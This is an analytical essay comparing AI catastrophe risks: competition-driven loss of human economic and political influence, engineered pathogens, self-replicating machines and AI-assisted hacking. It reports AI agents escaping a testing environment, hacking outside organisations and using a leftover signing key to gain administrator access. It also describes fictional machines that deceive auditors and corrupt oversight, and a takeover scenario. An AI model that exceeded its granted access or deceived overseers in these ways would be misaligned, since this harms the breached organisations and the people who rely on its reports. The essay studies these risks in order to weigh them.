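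Carl Shulman, another researcher, had made a similar argument in the 2021 discussion. He said that a handful of governments control much of the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If these governments' AI advisers did not lie to them, they would hear about the danger in time. Shulman granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought it unlikely. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a disaster caused by competing companies than one caused by competing states.

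Christiano's version of the story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), includes both kinds of failure. In it, people can no longer understand what automated factories and investment funds do, so they judge them by results. One fund turns out to be a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings. People respond with more cameras and audits, which the machines eventually learn to corrupt. Each machine tries to make things look good to people, whether or not they are. But people also keep using the machines because a country that stopped alone would fall behind militarily.

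Rohin Shah compared the two stories for a newsletter on alignment research. He thought each needed both coordination failure and misaligned AI, and would no longer be very plausible if people solved or greatly reduced either problem. Critch agreed. The production web is therefore poor support for the claim that coordination failure is a greater danger than misaligned AI.

Critch's own forecasts do not settle the ranking either. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a single takeover of the world. In 2024 he put roughly similar events at 50% and 35%. The gradual route went from more than three times as likely as the sudden one to less than one and a half times as likely. This shift suggests that such estimates have a weak basis.

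### Whether cleverer agents serve people worse

If the production web is partly an alignment failure, an objection from economics also applies to it. Hanson (2019) raised the objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, responding to an earlier story by Christiano in which automated institutions pursue easily measured targets, such as profits or few complaints, until people lose control. Economists have long studied agents who know more than the people who hire them. Hanson says this research has identified many things that make such agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and unclear results, but has not found that cleverer agents are worse. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest.

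He finds it plausible that the losses grow in proportion to the work. If an agent produces $100 of value and $20 is lost, an agent that produces $200 might lose $40, which leaves its employer with $160 instead of $80. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs helpers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that more capable helpers would leave the child worse off.

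Edward V was still a boy when he became king of England in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it shows why standard models of employment may be a poor guide here. These models generally assume that someone will enforce the contract, whereas Critch's firms become too powerful for any court to control. Hanson's list of difficulties also includes agents who can easily coordinate with one another, as the firms in the web do.

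Hanson's objection does not address all of Critch's argument. The research he cites is about agents and the people who hire them, while Critch also worries about bargaining between rival employers. Hanson accepts that useful AI systems might earn and save until they owned most of the world's capital, but he treats this as a separate concern.

### An economic route to physical destruction

The fast version of Critch's story is hard to distinguish from a direct catastrophe. A company releases programs that arrange business deals for a commission in its digital currency. Within a year, the programs run news sites, own property companies and give away houses. Early in the second year, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Three of the programs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six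 hours to assemble and leads to five more a day until its resources run out. Without the resource limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

Critch notes that "gray goo", a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that consume everything to copy themselves, is essentially an even faster variant of the economic disaster he describes. The two disasters therefore differ mainly in size and speed.

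The slower versions also depend on force. If the web's factories had no defences, a government could cut off their power or send in the army, though everyone who relied on them would suffer terribly. Economic competition could explain how machines came to control so much, but extinction also requires that people cannot regain control.

### Automated companies in 2025 and 2026

British financial firms already delegate work to AI agents, so the first stage of the story has begun in a limited form. But very few of them give the agents broad autonomy, so they are keeping the kind of checks that Critch expects competition to eliminate. This is mild evidence against him for now, though finance is heavily regulated and firms in other industries may be less careful.

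In a small experiment in 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI could manage a whole business by letting its AI, Claude, run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked. By the end of the year, newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit, although people could still talk them into bad deals. AI has improved a great deal since then, so those mistakes are a poor guide to what it could manage today.

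The next stage would require automated firms to win business because they are automated. This might happen if shopping agents favour the first offer they receive, as simulated ones have done, because a program can answer faster than a person. But even if developers left that bias uncorrected, replying quickly to customers takes far less automation than running a company without staff.

The physical part of a production web is further off. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for years, and parts of its factories run unattended for weeks at a time. It still relies on people at its suppliers, power companies and freight firms, and most of its customers are ordinary manufacturers. A production web would need all of these businesses to operate without people at the same time.

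The law would provide only weak protection. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human, but the companies in Critch's scenario keep their human boards until late in the story. A better warning sign would be a growing share of inter-company trade in which nobody on either side approves the deals or could explain them afterwards.

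## How people could lose economic and political influence

Critch's production web is mostly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to culture and government. It argues that people could slowly lose influence over all three, even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system plots against anyone.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up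 about 70%.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

But a society can need people's work and still treat them badly. Slave economies depended on the labour of people who had no rights. People can also have influence without working. Retired people vote, and rich democracies pay them pensions. Carvalho cites research that credits the American public pension system with reducing poverty in old age. Pensioners are a limited counterexample, though, because workers who expect to grow old themselves pay most of the taxes that support them. The claim makes most sense as one about bargaining power. People whose work is needed can threaten to withhold it, even if they don't always get much in return.

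### What changes when AI does the work

If AI replaces most human labour, people lose the wages that made them important customers and taxpayers. They also lose the ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would make institutions more effective at acting on the bad incentives they already have. For example, a media company that profits from addictive content could use AI to test far more versions of it.

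Competition would push companies to hand work over to AI, as in Critch's story, and governments would face the same pressure. Expecting automation would speed this up, because students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, and employers would have less reason to train them. Human work would then lose value even before AI could replace it.

People might have more music, films and companionship than ever but less say over which ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

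### Why one system may fail to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies to support everyone who lost their income, the problem would move to the state. Citizens would depend on the government instead of funding it, so it would need them less and have more power over them. Similarly, a government that protected people from harmful AI content would gain more control over what they could read and say.

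Kulveit and colleagues also point out that power in one system can do harm in another, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the companies' efforts, which suggests that societies can also correct such harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect such corrections to become harder because companies, governments and households would all have reasons to rely on AI at the same time.

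How far the damage would spread depends on how strong these links are, which they do not estimate. As in a fire sale, the losses would die out if each loss caused a smaller one, but would otherwise continue until people had no influence left.

### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative* disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, and *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They argue that relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment in two ways. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because people would have become minor customers.

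Losing influence would lead to extinction only if no government or wealthy owner anywhere could reserve enough for people to survive, and if this failure lasted. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume these conditions. They argue that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction" because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. But survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing. People who had lost nearly all their wealth could live on a tiny part of a huge economy unless someone took that too or pollution made the planet uninhabitable.

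*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably. It sets a demanding test. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and, permanently, any realistic means of getting it back. Delegating a decision to AI does not meet the test if people can still reverse it. The best reason Kulveit and colleagues give for expecting permanence is that AI could predict and suppress the kinds of protests and revolts that have limited governments in the past. Nobody can yet say whether such suppression would work in every country, or for how long.

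### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that can do almost any job would remove the financial reason. For example, a government that no longer taxed graduates' earnings would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

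Drago and Laine compare states that get their income from AI with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Rentier governments can neglect their people because they don't depend on them for revenue. Drago and Laine argue that AI might be worse than oil because it does not run out and keeps improving. It could also replace soldiers and officials, whom oil states still need. They consider a change in where governments get their money a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

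One of Drago and Laine's own examples shows that resource wealth can lead to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear. Omanis became much healthier, but Oman did not become a democracy, so their situation is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

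### What oil has done to democracy

Research on oil only partly supports the analogy. Ross (2013) reviews many studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil helps autocracies survive. As of that review, no country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Oil's effect on existing democracies is unclear, partly because few of them have much oil.

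Some researchers doubt even the effect on autocracies. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo warn that countries with and without oil may differ in other ways that explain their politics. Using data going back to 1800 and allowing for lasting differences between countries, they found no evidence that oil prevents democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had taken most of the profits. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, Haber and Menaldo's data showed this harmful effect.

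If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI income depends partly on who collects it. A country whose government relies on taxes from a few AI companies would be more like an oil state than a country whose citizens own shares in those companies would be. Ross also describes a field experiment in Indonesia that supports a link between taxation and accountability. People watched officials more closely when the experiment led them to think of public money as coming from taxes, but not when it presented the money as a windfall.

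Norway is the main counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and The Korea Times reports that a leading democracy index ranked the country among the top three in 2026. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* adds Canada and Denmark as stable democracies that produce oil, and notes that oil-rich dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democratic than other dictatorships there. Drago and Laine respond that Norway had a strong democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, which few countries can match. Their point is a good reason to worry about AI in autocracies and weak democracies, but it is fairly reassuring for countries that already have strong institutions.

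Norway is only a partial test of the theory, though, because about 70% of the state's revenue comes from other sources and the country still needs its workers. No country has yet had an economy in which most people's work was worth almost nothing.

### How the economy could become concentrated

Carvalho describes how AI companies might come to dominate the economy. Governments that want to stay ahead of rival countries exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help to finance and protect them. Cheap financing and light regulation let these companies buy up their suppliers and customers, in what he calls an "AI black hole". By then, other firms have dismissed their staff and reorganised around AI, so they cannot easily refuse to pay when its price rises. AI companies could also punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would have an effect much like a national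 strike.

AI could threaten democracy by ending the mutual dependence between classes. Feudal lords needed peasants, and factory owners needed healthy workers who would not revolt. Once AI and robots can do the work and suppress unrest, elites have no material reason to support public schools or a universal basic income. Rich families might even stop trading with everyone else. Carvalho imagines a family converting its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. Without wages or sales, the government would have little to tax.

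A completely self-sufficient family is hard to imagine, because one estate could hardly make computer chips and medicines as cheaply as it could buy them from specialised producers. Carvalho also accepts that concentration depends on AI being expensive and hard to copy. He thought cheap AI had become much more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones at lower cost. If many companies can offer similar AI, none of them can threaten to cut off a country.

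However, cheap AI would not restore workers' bargaining power or guarantee a basic income. A majority can still vote for a basic income even if the rich gain nothing from it, so the scenario also depends on democracy failing before voters use it to protect themselves. To guard against this, Carvalho wants competition policy to limit companies' control over the economy, not just the prices they charge, and suggests choosing some legislators by lot.

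### A smaller share of a larger economy

Most people could receive a smaller share of national income and still get richer, as long as output grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Most people live on wages, which add up to 60, and a few owners receive the rest. If AI raises output to 1,000 and the majority's share, including any benefits, drops to 10%, its income still rises from 60 to 100. If its share drops to 3%, its income halves to 30.

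Prices can change the result. The table shows whether the majority can still afford everything it used to buy, assuming that 18 of the original 60 went on housing, food and heating, which need land and energy. All amounts are measured in terms of ordinary goods such as clothes and software.

| Majority's share of output | Price of housing, food and heating | Majority's income | Cost of its old purchases |
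|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (before AI) | Original price | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | Original price | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 3 times as high | 100 | 96 |
| 10% | 10 times as high | 100 | 222 |
| 3% | Original price | 30 | 60 |

With a 10% share, the majority can still afford its old purchases until housing, food and heating cost about 3.2 times as much. If they cost ten times as much, its entire income would buy only 10 units of them, compared with the 18 it bought before. Cheap software would not make up for this loss. Tenants would suffer most, since homeowners would be partly protected.

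Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument for why this might happen. If labour and machines multiply but land does not, landowners can take a growing share of economic output. Wages could also fall below what a person needs to survive, because AI, unlike people, does not need food. But energy and chip supplies can grow, so their prices need not stay high. Land is the more lasting problem, though its price would rise tenfold only if automated industry needed much of the land people use.

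Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. In a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh, which both papers cite, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. In another version, AI remains unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

The shortage of memory chips is a small, real example of richer buyers outbidding others. AI data centres need large numbers of these chips, and their demand has made phones and computers more expensive. As a result, some people keep an old phone or go without.

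Higher prices alone are not a coordination failure. Chipmakers gain what phone buyers lose by paying more for the same chips. There is no obvious alternative that everyone would prefer, since chipmakers and AI companies would lose from a return to the old prices. Higher prices also encourage phone makers to use less memory and chipmakers to build more factories, which is the role Hayek described for prices.

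A coordination failure could develop if companies ordered more chips than they needed for fear that rivals would take the rest. Every buyer might prefer to order only what it could use, but none would want to cut back first. Rising prices cannot show whether this is happening, because genuine demand would raise them too. Either way, the shortage hurts people with little money. Chipmakers have a strong reason to end it by expanding supply, but nobody can expand the supply of land in the same way.

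### Shares and votes as safeguards

People could protect themselves by owning part of the automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough during rapid growth, because England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its early advantage. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they become destitute. A more practical problem is that many people own almost nothing. A national fund like Norway's would give them a share, but voters would have to create it while they still had the power.

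Voters could also demand higher taxes and a basic income. Drago and Laine warn that a country that did this might fall behind competitors that invested the money in AI. In the example above, however, restoring the majority's full income of 60 would take only 6% of an output of 1,000. Many rich countries already spend a larger share on public pensions. If housing, food and heating became ten times as expensive, restoring the old standard of living would take 22%, which would be a much greater competitive disadvantage.

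*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority but AI makes the real decisions. Each time officials skip human judgement to save time, they lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the AI later. This could happen, but the paper's account is a theory of how institutions might decay, not evidence that they will. Governments can slow the process by keeping enough trained staff to overrule an AI system and run a service without it.

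### What loyal AI could do

AI that does what people want might also help them keep their influence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists this in its guide *Gradual disempowerment* as one reason to think the problem may solve itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. An ordinary citizen could then have something like a personal lobbyist that reads every bill and objects to the harmful ones.

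Good advice does not remove competitive pressure, though. 80,000 Hours imagines a company's share price plummeting after its board overrules an AI that had the better business strategy. The directors might understand how they were losing control and still have a reason to give up more of it. AI could help competitors agree on limits and check that everyone respects them. Drago and Laine think this is possible but expect AI to replace workers first. A large company could also afford far more computing power for its AI delegates than a citizen could, so people could be unequally represented even if they had equal votes.

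These limits make loyal AI an incomplete solution, but it would still make extinction much less likely. People may give up control for profit when they face competition, but few would knowingly give up their food supply. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, uninterrupted AI progress. A long pause in progress would give institutions time to adapt.

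### Coups and lobbying

Some critics accept that people might lose power but think the cause is more likely to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than lost wages. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them, or at least not to resist. A small group that controlled automated weapons and surveillance could do without most of that cooperation. It could seize power in days, while most people still had well-paid jobs.

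One reply is that all these threats grow as people's work becomes less important, because strikes and tax revolts become less effective. Another is that economic pressure can act quickly in a crisis, as when the world wars forced governments to reorganise within a few years. But a crisis would also make a coup easier, and a coup requires fewer things to go wrong, since it does not depend on AI replacing most workers or on redistribution failing. A coup is therefore a serious alternative to the economic explanation, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is.

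The risk of a coup matters for the claim that coordination failure is the main risk, because a coup is a deliberate seizure of power and its leaders prefer the result. Preventing one means controlling who can command military AI, which a basic income would not do. Lobbying fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better, because companies that profit from AI have an incentive to lobby against rules that would limit it, and success gives them more money for further lobbying.

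### Attempts to measure lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how much AI contributes to them. None of these measures would be enough alone to show that people had lost influence. Labour's share of income could fall while citizens owned more company stock, and AI could write most of a law that elected politicians fully understood.

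*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies the problem at a smaller scale, examining patterns in real conversations with AI that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. It distinguishes this "situational" disempowerment from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Conversation records can therefore show whether individuals are giving up their own judgement, but not whether voters have lost control of their government. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents.

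Measuring influence over whole institutions is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, even within the armed forces alone. It suggests that researchers might eventually detect the problem by tracking changes over time. *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* says that existing democracy indexes record only damage that has already happened. It instead assesses how exposed each country is to such damage, based on conditions such as economic hardship, unreliable information and divided elites.

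A more direct test would be for a tax office or an army unit to switch off its AI systems for a day and see whether its staff could still do the work and change decisions the AI had made. If the results got worse each year, that would be a warning even if the economy was growing and elections went ahead as usual.

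## How these risks compare with pathogens, self-replicating machines and hacking

People who were slowly losing influence to AI would have years to notice, whereas they might have a few weeks to notice an engineered pathogen. Economic failure also differs from the direct routes to catastrophe in what has to be true first, how much evidence there is, how bad it could plausibly get and whether people could recover.

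None of the direct routes leads automatically to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the start of a disaster, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover as separate steps that each need their own evidence. Either a pathogen or a financial collapse would have to go through all four to cause extinction. The collapse might start, spread and go unstopped but still leave billions of people able to rebuild.

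### Engineered pathogens

AI could cause a pandemic only if it helped someone design or obtain a dangerous pathogen, a laboratory made the pathogen, and the pathogen spread faster than people could contain it. Most of the evidence is about whether AI can supply the expertise. In July 2025, OpenAI warned that its new ChatGPT Agent could help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

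The economist Noah Smith cites a more exact result in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion. On a hard practical test about fixing problems in virus laboratories, virologists with doctorates scored 22.1% on average in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. AI has improved a lot since then, so a lack of expert advice is probably no longer the main obstacle, but someone with excellent advice still needs equipment, materials and practice.

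Smith wrote the post to explain why he worries more about catastrophe than he did in 2023. Back then he thought chatbots couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. He didn't foresee that they would soon write and run software by themselves. He now imagines a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art AI. The AI designs 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases, then hacks into automated laboratories to make and release them.

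Smith says he doesn't know whether this is possible. It would take laboratories that can make viruses without staff noticing, and designs that work the first time. He asked GPT-5.2, and its reply was that new viruses still need experimental testing, and that one or a few "good enough" pathogens are a more realistic danger than a hundred perfect ones.

A single virus that infected everyone and killed 90% of them would leave about 800 million people alive, roughly the world's population in 1750. That would be the worst disaster in history, and it might end industrial civilisation for a long time. Extinction would require more, such as further viruses that killed the survivors or machines that hunted them down.

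### Self-replicating machines

The evidence is thinnest for self-replicating machines. A machine that copies itself without human help has to get its own materials and make its own parts, including computer chips. Smith argues that an AI would need to control mining and refining, chip factories, data centres and robot manufacturing before it could safely do without people. He expects AI to depend on people in the physical world for years, because robotics is still rudimentary.

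He also expects an AI advanced enough to run all this to prefer peaceful coexistence, since richer human societies tend to be more peaceful. This is weak reassurance. Rich societies trade with one another partly because each has something the others want, but people might have little to offer such an AI.

A microscopic version would not need mines or robots. Smith quotes a 2022 scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins. It then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory that builds more advanced ones. Living cells show that microscopic things can copy themselves, but not that anyone, or any AI, could design a tiny factory that makes whatever its designer wants, let alone without years of failed experiments.

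The faster the machines multiply, the less warning people would get. If they started with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity, they would match the rest after about ten doublings. That would take ten years if they doubled every year, and governments could watch it happen, but only ten days if they doubled every day. Ordinary factories take years to build, so doubling every day would require the kind of technology for which there is least evidence.

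Software that copies itself is much easier to make than a machine that does, and computer worms have been copying themselves for decades. An AI that spread this way would still need people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware, so for now this risk is best grouped with hacking.

### Hacking

AI-assisted hacking is already happening. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had taken over programs that security testers use to direct AI agents, and combined them with cheap AI models. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking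 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that security companies were also tracking a rise.

However, the agents exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though future versions may be stealthier. Three weeks earlier, British officials had seen software makers find and fix far more flaws than before, but no matching rise in attacks that exploited flaws, as Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports. Some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced older kinds of attack, or the rise may have taken a few weeks to appear.

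In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into outside organisations with no human attacker directing them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations as early as December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

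OpenAI says its models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes agents that used a flaw to take full control of a machine and then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login. The agents did not need to be hostile to do any of this, because using other people's computers helped them pursue their goal.

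The abilities behind these incidents are growing quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the tests, so the public could not get the same help as easily.

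The simulation copied the office network of a company that produces sensitive research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Wrecking a power station is very different from stealing research, and often requires knowledge of the particular equipment. But the head of Britain's cyber agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

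Tractors, harvesters and food factories in rich countries run on software, and AI will soon write most of it. If such an attack stopped the software working and few people could still repair it, Smith thinks the whole population would begin to starve within a few weeks. It would take longer than that, because the world usually holds enough grain for almost four months and hundreds of millions of farmers use little machinery. But the grain is unevenly spread, and lorries, ports and payments run on software too. Smith ranks this danger below engineered viruses because several companies make AI, so people could probably use one company's system to repair the damage done by another's.

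Hacking alone could cause long blackouts and many deaths, but it could hardly kill everyone unless the hackers took control of something more lethal, such as weapons or a virus laboratory. Past cyberattacks have been far milder. NotPetya, one of the costliest, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

### Could defenders keep up?

Many arguments for ranking direct catastrophe as the top risk assume that a sufficiently advanced AI would win any fight. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a detailed reply, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI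 2027*.

Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the attacker almost godlike technology while everyone else's defences stay about the same. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and people who could do that could also protect themselves from germs. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant tests, so that infected people stay at home, by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which makes a combined factor of 18.

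A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. All of Buterin's defences together would divide this by 18, to about 0.8, so an outbreak would die out. Smith's imaginary viruses would be harder to stop. The original strain of Covid spread to about three people per case, so a virus ten times as contagious would spread to 30, or about 1.7 with the defences. The outbreak would still grow, but more slowly, which would give people more time.

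Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers in the end, because software makers can use the same AI to find flaws before releasing their programs. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more for now, since AI systems that defend networks by themselves are not yet mature enough to trust. Both could be right, because old software takes years to replace and the most dangerous period may be before it has been replaced.

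Buterin also thinks people could resist an extremely persuasive AI if they had a slightly weaker one on their side. Kokotajlo objects that there may be no such AI. In his scenario, the leading company absorbs or crushes its competitors, and nearly all advanced technology comes from systems that share the attacker's goals. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that these systems could fail to build a crucial defence, or build a poor one. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest if there are many independent AI developers, but that is also when companies and countries have most reason to race one another.

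He says a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise that people would win. He hopes a good chance of failure would deter an AI from attacking. That might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, but it would do little to deter Smith's terrorist.

### Six tests

The table compares the routes by the same tests. Several entries are judgements, especially those on machines that nobody has built.

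| | Economic failure | Engineered pathogen | Self-replicating machines | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be true first** | AI does much of people's work, or handles much of their money, and governments respond badly | Someone makes and releases a pathogen that works | Machines can build every part of themselves | AI agents find weak software |
| **Evidence so far** | Many crashes, though AI caused none of the major ones | AI beats experts on laboratory questions | Partly automated factories | Real attacks and break-ins |
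| **Speed** | Hours for a bank run, years for lost jobs | Weeks to months | Days to decades | Minutes to weeks |
| **Warning time** | Months or years, except in a run | Weeks, or less if symptoms appear late | Years, unless the machines are microscopic | Often none before a particular attack |
| **Worst plausible outcome** | Long depression, or a permanent loss of influence | Death of most people | Extinction | Long blackouts and hunger |
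| **Chance of recovery** | High after a crash, unknown after a loss of influence | Fair, if enough people survive | Low | High, if people can still repair the systems |

Economic failure ranks highest on the first two tests. It requires no malice, malfunction or new physics, since ordinary companies can cause it with AI that works exactly as they wish. Laboratory security and better software security do nothing to prevent it. Someone who thinks that most people are decent, most AI will be obedient and exotic weapons won't work can discount most of the direct danger, but hardly any of the economic danger.

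Failures in how a society allocates resources can also kill people on an enormous scale, without anyone attacking them. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions, largely because the government took grain from villages based on false harvest reports. But China's population was growing again within a few years, and the cause was a dictatorship that people could not contradict, which is quite different from competition between firms.

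The argument for ranking direct catastrophe first depends on the last two rows. Economies have recovered from every modern crash. Earlier recoveries were sometimes very slow. After the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome lost most of its people and took well over a thousand years to regain its old size, but war and plague contributed to that decline, so it was not purely economic. Extinction also needs a physical cause, such as disease, hunger, poison or violence. Anyone who argues that economic failure could kill everyone has to explain which of these it would lead to and why nobody anywhere would escape.

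Past recoveries are limited evidence here because after every crash, employers who wanted to produce again had to hire people. If AI could do the work instead, output might recover without most people's incomes recovering.

Smith's ranking depends partly on his values. He thinks AI will inevitably leave humanity with little power. This makes him wistful and a little sad, but he finds it "not particularly terrifying", because a kind AI might look after people well. He is frightened of AI that kills people. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of control is nearly as bad as extinction could accept all his predictions and still rank the dangers differently.

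The comparison also depends on whether "main risk" means the most likely danger or the one with the greatest expected harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economic disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, while a pandemic has a 1% chance and would kill a billion. The economic disaster is 20 times as likely, but the pandemic accounts for five times as many expected deaths (10 million compared with 2 million). With real numbers, the most likely danger and the most harmful one could easily be different too.

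### The race between developers

Coordination failure can also make the direct routes more dangerous. Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from any work they slow down, and he doubts that laboratories around the world will keep people involved in virus research if full automation is faster. In his account, this competition helps create the terrorist's opportunity to cause harm.

AI developers face similar pressure when they decide how carefully to test their systems. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion to the first to reach it. If both test thoroughly or both skip the tests, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips them, it wins nine times out of ten. If the winner skipped the tests, its AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs each company $200 billion and the rest of the world $10 trillion. The table shows the companies' average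 gains in billions of dollars, with company A's gain listed first.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 1, 81 |
| **A skips tests** | 81, 1 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies skip the tests and end up with 40 each instead of 50. The rest of the world loses an average of $500 billion.

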